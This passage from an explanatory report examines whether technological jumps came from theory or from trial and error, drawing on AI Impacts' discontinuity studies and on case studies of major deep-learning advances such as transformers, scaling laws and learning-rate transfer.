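Trial and error depends most on cheap trials, which the Wrights had. Their rival Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had $50,000 from the War Department, while the brothers spent about $1,000. After successfully flying unmanned models, Langley built a full-sized aircraft and launched it with a pilot from the roof of a houseboat. It fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again that December. Each attempt took months of work and gave him almost no information about how the aircraft would handle in the air. When a single trial is extremely expensive, as with the first atomic bombs, engineers have to rely heavily on calculation.

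Inventors also need quick and clear feedback. Wilbur Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years of gliding, which is very little practice for learning to balance. With their wind tunnel, the Wright brothers could get an answer in minutes. Cornish engineers could compare engines every month, but a canner might not learn for a year that a batch had gone bad, and by then could not tell which step had failed. Noisy results also slow progress, because halving the random error in an average takes four times as many trials.

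Finally, trial and error works better when inventors can change the parts separately. The Wrights could study lift in a tunnel, balance on a kite and steering on a glider, and deal with the engine last. Weick's team could not do this with the Fokker, because an engine cover that worked well in the nose was useless under the wing.

Faster trials can only partly make up for interacting parts. A computer that could simulate a million pumps a day would test every combination of 20 interacting choices in little more than a day. Forty interacting choices have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take the same computer 3,000 years.

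## How often has technology jumped, and did science cause the jumps?

Large jumps in technology are uncommon but not extremely rare, and new science clearly caused only a few of them. Most of the evidence comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop. The group spent several years searching the history of ships, bridges, explosives, telegraphs and other technologies for discontinuities, meaning single advances far above the past trend.

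### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. We would expect it to have reached 610 by now, but a new device reaches 800. That is 200 units of progress, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general,

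discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years since the last value

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance but only when very cold, are a real example of a jump. Between 1911 and 1986, physicists raised the highest known superconducting temperature from about 4 kelvins to 35, an average of 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1987 a compound called YBCO reached 93 kelvins. At the old rate, the extra 58 kelvins would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a discontinuity of 140 years.

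Many technologies improve by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount. For these, the researchers calculate how long it would have taken to get from the last value to the new one at the old growth rate.

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look enormous in slow-moving technologies. A 1,000-year discontinuity in a technology that improves by 0.1% a year makes it about 2.7 times better, while a ten-year discontinuity in one that improves by 40% a year makes it 29 times better.

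The answer also depends on the curve that researchers fit to past data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a straight line or steady percentage growth unless the data very clearly followed some other shape. For the largest ships of the British Royal Navy between 1637 and 1876, this gave 11 discontinuities in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity. But a hyperbola, a curve that keeps getting steeper until it shoots up to infinity, also fits these ships well and, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, leaves no discontinuities of more than ten years. The hyperbola isn't a very trustworthy guide either, because it predicts infinitely large ships in about 1869.

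To deal with doubtful cases, a researcher judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed this test "robust", and it calls a discontinuity of at least 100 years "large".

### What the search found

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them large. A single event can break several records, so the 88 came from 63 events. Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities.

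We can't infer from these numbers how often technology jumps in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It collected around ninety suggestions, some from people who hoped to earn a reward, and searched Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. It then investigated the trends it could find data for. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound.

The 38 trends were chosen in a search for jumps, so the figures for how often they jumped are an upper bound, and they are fairly low. Twenty-six of the trends had no large, robust discontinuity anywhere in the period studied. Such jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend, and smaller steps made up the rest. The large jumps occurred about once per thousand years, but that figure is hard to interpret because some of the trends go back thousands of years to times with poor records.

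Several famous inventions were not clear jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. They already had a fairly effective but unpleasant drug. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing the seeds from cotton, may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are too poor to be sure. The printing press mainly sped up the growth of book production in western Europe, which had been doubling every 104 years and soon after the press arrived was doubling every 43.

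Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that someone should check. If it is right, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, and the faster trend may matter more than the jump that started it.

### Size jumps more than usefulness

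AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measured. Some tracked product features, which are desirable but far from a product's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Others tracked product performance, which is closer to that purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day. Others tracked technical features, which are physical quantities such as the intensity of a light.

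| What the trend measured | Trends | Discontinuities over ten years | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 88 | 39 |

Product features account for 32 of the 39 large discontinuities, and product performance for none. One likely reason is that someone rich enough can build a much taller tower with existing methods, whether or not it is worth the money. Sudden leaps are harder to make in something customers badly want, because many people have already been trying to improve it.

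None of the six performance trends had a large discontinuity, which is unlikely to be pure luck even with so few trends. Of the other 32 trends, 15 had one. If performance trends were just as prone to jump, and independent of one another, there would be only about a 2% chance that none of the six did. However, AI Impacts also mentions two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, that look like jumps of more than a thousand years each. It evidently didn't count them because it suspected it was missing records of earlier machines. The 73 jumps in product features are also less impressive than they look, because ships and tall structures supplied around half of all 88 discontinuities, and one tower can set records in several overlapping trends.

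### A count without the selection problem

Estimating how often technology jumps requires a list of technologies that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including aviation, radar and condoms. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He then assumed that about a third of those 12 would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules, which would leave four in 50, or 8%.

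This avoids the selection problem, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement. Sempere acknowledged that someone with an interest in discontinuities might see too many. Some of his decisions are debatable. For example, he defended counting the transistor partly because one type, the MOSFET, allowed much greater miniaturisation, though he accepted that it was worse than its rival for its first few years.

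A member of the AI Impacts team replied that some of the 50 categories, such as robotics, are so broad that they would probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps were very rare. Sempere checked and found that big discontinuities were equally common in broad and narrow categories, at 24%. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of his 50 technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three. That roughly agrees with his assumption of a third, but eight cases are far too few to confirm it.

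Another critic thought the whole exercise was nearly useless, because anyone who digs through enough archives can make a development look continuous, and this does not help people who were not watching the numbers. European ships may have improved gradually, but the Aztecs would not have experienced them that way. The objection is a good warning against being reassured by a smooth trend. It weakens Sempere's count less, because he was willing to call very fast progress a discontinuity even when it came in several steps, as radar did during the Second World War.

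Sempere estimated that about one technology in ten has a large, robust jump at some point in its history. That figure is very uncertain, but it is a better estimate for an ordinary technology than the 32% of trends in which AI Impacts found such a jump.

### What lay behind the ten clearest jumps

The last column of this table classifies AI Impacts' ten large, robust events by how much science contributed to them. The classification is this report's, not AI Impacts', and some of its entries are debatable.

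| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Ambition and resources |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Engineering based on older science |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | Money, ambition and iron |
| Second working Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Engineering guided by a newer theory |
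| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Wartime demand |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military crossing | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 | Demand and a new theory of bridges |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | New basic science and a huge budget |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military crossing | about 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
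| YBCO, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | Basic research without an accepted theory |

Gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in a record when a technology has to pass some threshold before it counts. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace points out that if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aircraft could not fly that far until 1919, and by then sixteen years of improvements had made them about four times as fast as the liners, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in one day.

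Missiles had to make an even bigger leap. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a certain speed to cover a certain distance. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its average horizontal speed when launched at 45 degrees is

average speed = √(g × R ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the distance. For an Atlantic crossing of about 1,600 miles, this comes to roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft to cross in 1945 averaged 288 knots, so the first missile with enough range was bound to set an extraordinary record, however gradually rockets had improved.

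The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, while the previous record was around one mile. Yet it may not have been much of a technical advance. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier, but nobody wanted one until the German army decided to frighten Parisians.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best example of science causing a jump. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had no weapon in mind, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, and in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only a small amount of the rare isotope uranium-235. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery.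 Project Hindsight, by comparison, found that undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon.

Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight, or two doublings. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, or about 11 doublings beyond the best chemical explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress. It attributes the jump to the huge difference between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the chain reaction, which people often assume was the cause.

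There was no clear jump in cost. AI Impacts estimates that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, even without its share of the development costs. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* finds that the two cost about the same during the war, but estimates that by 1950 attacking a city with atomic bombs cost about a tenth as much as firebombing it.

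The US government spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on developing the atomic bomb, and this sudden investment was one of the causes of the jump. But nobody could have built a bomb in 1930, however much they spent, because nobody knew about fission. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the bomb was already worth building when physicists realised it was possible, so governments did not have to save up for it. If physicists had known about fission a century earlier, there might have been a long period of small, unprofitable attempts.

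### The Atlantic cables

The telegraph cables are a more mixed case. The basic science was already old in 1858. Hans Christian Ørsted had discovered in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle, and by the 1840s companies were sending telegrams over land. But a signal that entered a long undersea cable as a sharp pulse came out as a slow swell, and the people in charge of the Atlantic cable disagreed about why.

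William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, had worked out an explanation in 1854. An undersea cable stores electric charge along its length, and the current has to fill it before much reaches the far end. Thomson's theory implied that

delay is proportional to r × c × L²

where r is the electrical resistance of a mile of wire, c is the charge that a mile of cable can store at a given voltage, and L is the length of the cable. If the length doubles, the signal takes four times as long to build up. A thicker copper wire reduces r, and thicker insulation reduces c.

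The cable company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, was a surgeon who had taught himself telegraphy. His experiments had persuaded him that Thomson was wrong and that a thin wire would work. The company laid a thin cable, and Whitehouse tried to force signals through it with coils that produced around 2,000 volts. The high voltage probably ruined insulation that was already faulty, and the cable failed within weeks. While it worked, the operators depended on a very sensitive detector that Thomson had invented.

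According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the cable took more than 16 hours to carry a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria. Grace calculates that any message over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The 2,085-year jump is for a 140-character message.

The 1866 cable had more insulation and almost three times as much copper per mile. In Thomson's formula, tripling the copper reduces r, and therefore the delay, to a third. With his detectors at each end, the new cable could carry about eight words a minute, roughly 80 times as many as the old one.

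Whitehouse's failure shows how badly practical experience can mislead a builder who misunderstands the results of very expensive trials. But the first jump did not depend on Thomson being right, because even a terrible cable could carry a short message faster than a ship. Cyrus Field, the American businessman who led all five attempts and kept raising money after the early failures, mattered more. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought the telegraph across the Atlantic years earlier.

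The jump also disappears under a broader measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the amount of information a system can carry per second by the distance it covers, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. The page contains some errors that AI Impacts has not corrected, but the group doubts they affect this conclusion.

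### A superconductor that theory seemed to forbid

YBCO came from basic research but not from a theory. Three American physicists had published a very successful theory of superconductivity in 1957, and other physicists took it to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvins. Most physicists had been looking at metals, but in 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at around 35 kelvins in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen.

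Paul Chu's team in Houston squeezed the new ceramic and found that pressure further raised the temperature at which it superconducted. Chu and Maw-Kuen Wu, who worked in Alabama, hoped to get the same effect by replacing some of the atoms with smaller ones. In January 1987 Wu's group tried yttrium in place of lanthanum, and the material superconducted at 93 kelvins. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 kelvins, so the new material could be cooled with it instead of liquid helium, which is much more expensive.

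The substitution was an informed guess, and it succeeded beyond what the reasoning behind it could explain, because YBCO has a different crystal structure from the ceramic the researchers were trying to improve. There was no accepted explanation of why either material superconducted, and physicists were still arguing about it decades later. The old theory may even have delayed the discovery by making the search look hopeless.

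The superconductor YBCO is a reason to distinguish basic research from theory, though people who say that science drives technology often treat them as the same thing. Physicists studying superconductivity found YBCO, which counts against the claim that technology owes little to basic research. But they found it by changing an ingredient and testing the result, much as an engineer might improve a firebox.

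Most discoveries in basic science don't cause jumps. Grace looked briefly at a list of major discoveries and estimated that about 70 from the twentieth century were comparable to those behind the atomic bomb and the superconductor YBCO. Far fewer of them probably gave people a new ability immediately. Science was behind some of the most dramatic jumps, but a discovery alone is a poor reason to expect another jump.

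### The *Great Eastern*

Science had much less to do with the *Great Eastern*, which the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed to carry passengers to the Far East without stopping for coal. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier one. AI Impacts calculates discontinuities of 416 years in tonnage and 407 years in weight, or only 11 to 13 years if ship size was growing hyperbolically.

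Brunel did have some simple theory. Doubling every dimension of a ship lets it hold about eight times as much coal but increases water resistance only about four times, so it can travel further. He also had iron to build with. The longest wooden warships of the time were about 335 feet long and their seams were opening under the strain, while the *Great Eastern* measured 692 feet. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* describes Brunel as skipping ahead during the change from wooden to metal ships.

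There were never enough passengers for the Far East, so the *Great Eastern* crossed the Atlantic instead. It lost money for years until new owners used it to lay the 1866 telegraph cable. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899. If the *Great Eastern* had been the result of a breakthrough in shipbuilding, other companies would probably have copied it much sooner. It was possible mainly because Brunel wanted it and found people to pay for it.

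### Do devices built from theory start out better?

The atomic bomb and the steam engine suggest that a device designed from theory may start close to its physical limit, while one developed by tinkering starts far below it. Physicists understood fission before they built a bomb, and the first bombs destroyed cities. Engineers built steam engines long before anyone understood heat, and the early ones wasted more than 99% of their fuel.

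The bombs themselves don't fit this rule. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but only around one kilogram, less than 2%, underwent fission before the explosion blew the rest apart. The Nagasaki bomb fissioned roughly a sixth of its plutonium. According to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), by 1960 some devices had a thousand times the energy density of the first bomb. Hydrogen bombs, which also use fusion, account for much of that improvement, but the first atomic bombs were still far from the limit.

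They were devastating because uranium contains so much energy. Completely fissioning one kilogram releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. A bomb that weighed more than four tons and left nearly all its uranium unfissioned could still be thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

Theory made the designers so sure of the uranium bomb that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium design and tested it in the New Mexico desert first. Korzekwa notes that their predictions of its power varied widely and that some expected it to fail.

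Korzekwa, a physicist who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, thinks first versions are almost always terrible, whatever their origins. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first aircraft to fly across non-stop crash-landed in Ireland. He explains that inventors who want to reach a milestone concentrate on the one quality they need and sacrifice the rest. An aircraft that only has to cross the ocean once, for example, can carry fuel at the expense of almost everything else. In the same way, the first Atlantic cable was nearly useless but still set a record 2,000 years ahead of the trend.

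The laser shows that an invention based on theory can still have a poor first version. Einstein described the process behind it in 1917, and Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, later said that somebody could have built one by about 1930. Theodore Maiman built the first one in 1960. His laser was too dim to make a spot that he could photograph for publication, and a leading physics journal rejected his paper. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* found that the laser caused no substantial discontinuity when it appeared.

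Lasers then improved quickly. The intensity of the brightest light doubled about every four months for the next fifteen years according to AI Impacts, or every six months according to Korzekwa. Even the slower rate amounts to 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. Townes knew from theory that lasers would be powerful, but engineers still had to develop powerful ones.

The actual jump in light intensity had come in the 1940s from a much cruder device. Scientists working on the atomic bomb needed bright flashes to photograph explosions, so they surrounded high explosives with argon gas. The shock wave heated the argon to about 25,000 kelvins, compared with 4,000 or 5,000 for earlier sources. The energy a hot object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so going from 5,000 to 25,000 kelvins multiplies it by 5⁴, or 625. AI Impacts estimated that this was about 1,000 years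 of progress, though it did not judge the jump robust. The argon flash used no fundamentally new physics, and people could probably have made one sooner if they had wanted such a bright light.

Korzekwa's claim also has weaknesses. He drew most of his examples from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps, and he did not check the pattern statistically. He presented it as one of four patterns in the history of technology and thought there was about an even chance that at least one of the four was mostly wrong.

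Korzekwa regards the atomic bomb as the clearest exception and thinks the scarcity of its materials helps explain it. About 90% of the project's cost went towards building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. Nobody was going to use a bomb's worth of either on a crude demonstration, especially in a secret wartime project. If the materials had been cheap, he thinks the scientists would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon.

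Scarcity is a good explanation for why the first bomb had to work, but not for how its designers succeeded. Langley's expensive aircraft also had to work the first time, and it fell into the river. The bomb's designers could calculate and measure much of what they needed before they had enough material for a weapon. They also had a crude first version of a kind in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. It was a pile of graphite and uranium about 20 feet high, and it produced half a watt.

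## Did the main advances in AI come from theory or from trial and error?

Most of the main advances in AI came from trial and error, but very little of it was blind. Researchers usually started from old mathematics or a rough idea of why a method might help, tested the method, and then looked for a proper explanation, which in several cases they are still looking for.

### The alchemy dispute

In a December 2017 award speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, according to the AI news site Synced (2017). He meant that researchers had many tricks that worked but could not explain why.

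Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that devices have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them. His examples were the telescope and optics, the steam engine and thermodynamics, the aeroplane and aerodynamics, radio and information theory, and the computer and computer science. He wrote that criticising his field for lacking a theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot.

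The steam engine and the aeroplane are good examples of inventions that came before the theory explaining them, although their inventors borrowed some science. The telescope is a fairly good example too. Dutch spectacle makers had telescopes by 1608, and Johannes Kepler published an explanation of how they worked in 1611. But his explanation also led him to a better design, so theory became useful within three years.

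Radio is a poor example of invention preceding theory. James Clerk Maxwell predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi sent messages with them in the 1890s. Claude Shannon published information theory in 1948, long after the first broadcasts, but radio's inventors depended on Maxwell's theory, not Shannon's. The computer could support either side. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one, but Konrad Zuse finished a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, apparently without knowing of Turing's paper. "Almost always" is therefore too strong, especially since LeCun chose the examples himself and left out the atomic bomb and the laser.

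LeCun had a better argument from his own field. He wrote that researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though they often worked well, in favour of methods that, unlike neural networks, came with a guarantee that training would succeed. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light. He probably exaggerates the harm, because slow computers and small datasets also held neural networks back. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post by a theorist, partly agrees with him but adds that the well-lit spot is a sensible place to start for understanding the terrain.

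In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would show a newcomer what each part of a system does. Hutson, in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, reports that Rahimi and his collaborators followed the speech with a paper in April 2018 that documented examples of the problem and proposed remedies. One remedy, according to the news article *Google AI Expert*, was to delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time and test whether the rest still worked. Researchers could follow this proposal and still invent methods without a theory, which was the right LeCun was defending.

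### Five advances

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Researchers train it by measuring its error, called the loss, on examples and repeatedly changing the weights to reduce the loss.

Backpropagation is the method for working out how to change a network's weights, and it owes more to mathematics than the other four advances do. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With an input of 1 and weights of 2 and 3, it outputs 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1, and the chain rule of calculus gives the slope of that error as 6 for the first weight and 4 for the second. Subtracting a hundredth of its slope from each weight makes them 1.94 and 2.96, and the output falls to 5.74. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in one pass, working backwards from the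 error.

The chain rule dates from the seventeenth century, and the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970, without neural networks in mind. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed by experiment that networks trained this way could learn useful internal features. Calculus gave the slope but didn't guarantee that following it downhill would produce a good network, and researchers found out that it could by trying. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) still list why such simple methods can train such complicated networks as an open problem. Part of the answer seems to be that having a huge number of weights makes training easier.

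Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, came with a theory that was probably wrong. The method rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers so that, across each batch of training examples, they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. This makes networks train faster and more reliably. Ioffe and Szegedy thought it worked because each layer no longer had to keep adjusting to changes in the layers before it.

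*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation by adding random noise after the rescaling. The noise changed at every step, so each layer's inputs were less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one without it. The paper proposed instead that the method makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The slope at one point is then a better guide to the slope a little further on, so training can safely take bigger steps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggested another reason, that the method separates the length of a set of weights from its direction. Most deep networks already used batch normalisation while the reason it worked was still unsettled, just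 as canners had used Appert's method while believing that it worked by removing oxygen.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, processed text one word at a time, so computers couldn't process the words in parallel. The transformer handles all the words at once and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from any of them. The researchers had sound engineering reasons for wanting this, and attention had already improved earlier translation systems. But they had no theory predicting that attention could replace the older sequential design altogether. They trained many versions and compared the translations. Their paper, "Attention Is All You Need", mainly reports that a design worked, as do many of the papers that AI patents cite.

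Later refinements often had even less theory behind them. When Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, introduced a component called SwiGLU in 2020, he offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence". No one has yet fully explained why transformers work so well. Simon and colleagues point out that in image recognition, an older kind of network does about as well as transformers given the same data, computing power and training recipe. So the details of the design may matter less than they seem to, at least for images.

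Scaling laws are measurements, not devices. Researchers at Baidu in 2017 and OpenAI in 2020 trained networks of many sizes and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve:

loss = E + A ÷ Cᵅ

C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. If α is 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss. The curve lets a company estimate how good a large model will be before paying to train it. But Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the loss follows this kind of curve or what determines α. They compare scaling laws to Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws for planets, which people also used to make predictions long before anyone could derive them from deeper principles.

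Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, arrived in 2024 as AI progress was speeding up. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, that September, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe in January 2025. In training, the model attempts mathematics and programming problems, a computer checks the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. This method had plenty of theory behind it, since Williams, of the 1986 backpropagation paper, had published a basic version of the update rule in 1992. But the theory didn't specify how good a language model had to be for such training to work well. DeepSeek found that a strong model needed little more than a reward for correct answers, and that it began to write longer solutions and recheck its work without having seen examples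 of this. Researchers have since argued about whether the training creates new abilities or mostly brings out ones the model already had.

### A theory that guided practice

Theory has sometimes come before practice. The best-known case concerns the learning rate, how far training moves the weights at each step (a hundredth of the slope in the example above). Researchers can find a good learning rate for a small network by trying several, but for a very large one a single attempt may cost millions of dollars. They can't simply reuse the small network's rate either. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a network's best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold when the network grew from 256 units per layer to 8,192.

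Greg Yang, Edward Hu and their colleagues solved this by studying what happens as a network's layers become infinitely wide. A sum of n random numbers grows only as √n, because many of them cancel, but a sum of n numbers that all push the same way grows as n. A network's weights start out random, while the changes that training makes to them are related to the inputs and so tend to push together. The same small change to every weight therefore has a bigger effect in a wider network. For most layers, with the widely used training method Adam, the theory gives a simple correction:

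learning rate for the large network = learning rate for the small network ÷ m

where m is how many times wider the large network is. Using this and related rules, the team chose settings on a model with 40 million weights and copied them to one with 6.7 billion. It beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the search for settings cost only 7% as much as training the model.

Many developers of open models adopted versions of these rules. But *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. According to the theory, the weights of a network 16 times as wide should change a quarter as much at each step, relative to their size. Kosson's team measured how strongly weight changes affected each layer's output and found that the difference between wide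 and narrow networks soon disappeared. For most of training, the relative changes should therefore be the same at any width.

The rules worked anyway because of weight decay, a routine that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The version of weight decay that practitioners had found to work best gradually cancels the theory's correction. This leaves wide networks with a gentler start, and the team could get most of that benefit by raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research showing that the rules help mainly in the early stages.

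This was still a success for theory, because it gave engineers a procedure that took little compute and that years of guessing had not produced. But it took experiments to show which version worked and, later, why. This case is also an exception. Simon and colleagues, who are trying to build a theory of deep learning and have good reason to stress theory's importance, admit that it plays little role in the field's daily practice.

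### Removing innovations one by one

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations were responsible. Roughly as Rahimi had recommended, they took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

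| Innovation | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of words | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for changing the learning rate during training | under 1.05 times |

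The savings were also smaller in combination. When the team reversed four post-2017 changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 implied by the individual results. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

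Together, the tested innovations, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. Adding published estimates for innovations that were hard to test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76 times, far less than a 22,000-fold gain.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, so ten times as much compute removed about 14% of an LSTM's avoidable loss but 19% of a transformer's. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the scale of leading models in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. The smaller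 innovations since 2017 hardly changed α, so they reduce the compute needed by about the same proportion at any size.

The other innovation that depended on scale corrected a mistake. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implied that a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that the model and the text should both grow about tenfold. The OpenAI researchers were wrong partly because their experiments were too small. Following their advice wasted little compute at first, but more as models grew.

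Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of leading models in 2023, the transformer saved a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, it is fair to divide them by their logarithms. The transformer then accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88%.

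Gundlach's team concludes that progress was more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements and rare changes of architecture. The trends looked smooth largely because of spending. The compute behind leading models grew about fourfold a year, and each increase widened the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, even in years when nobody invented anything important. The team calculates that a series of growing transformers would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

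The exact figures are very uncertain. The 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² operations, some 65,000 times more than the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ needed to train a model with 29 million weights as the team describes. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even in the more cautious of the team's two tests. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, since few people have worked on scaling LSTMs. The two largest innovations still accounted for most of the gain in every variation the team tried.

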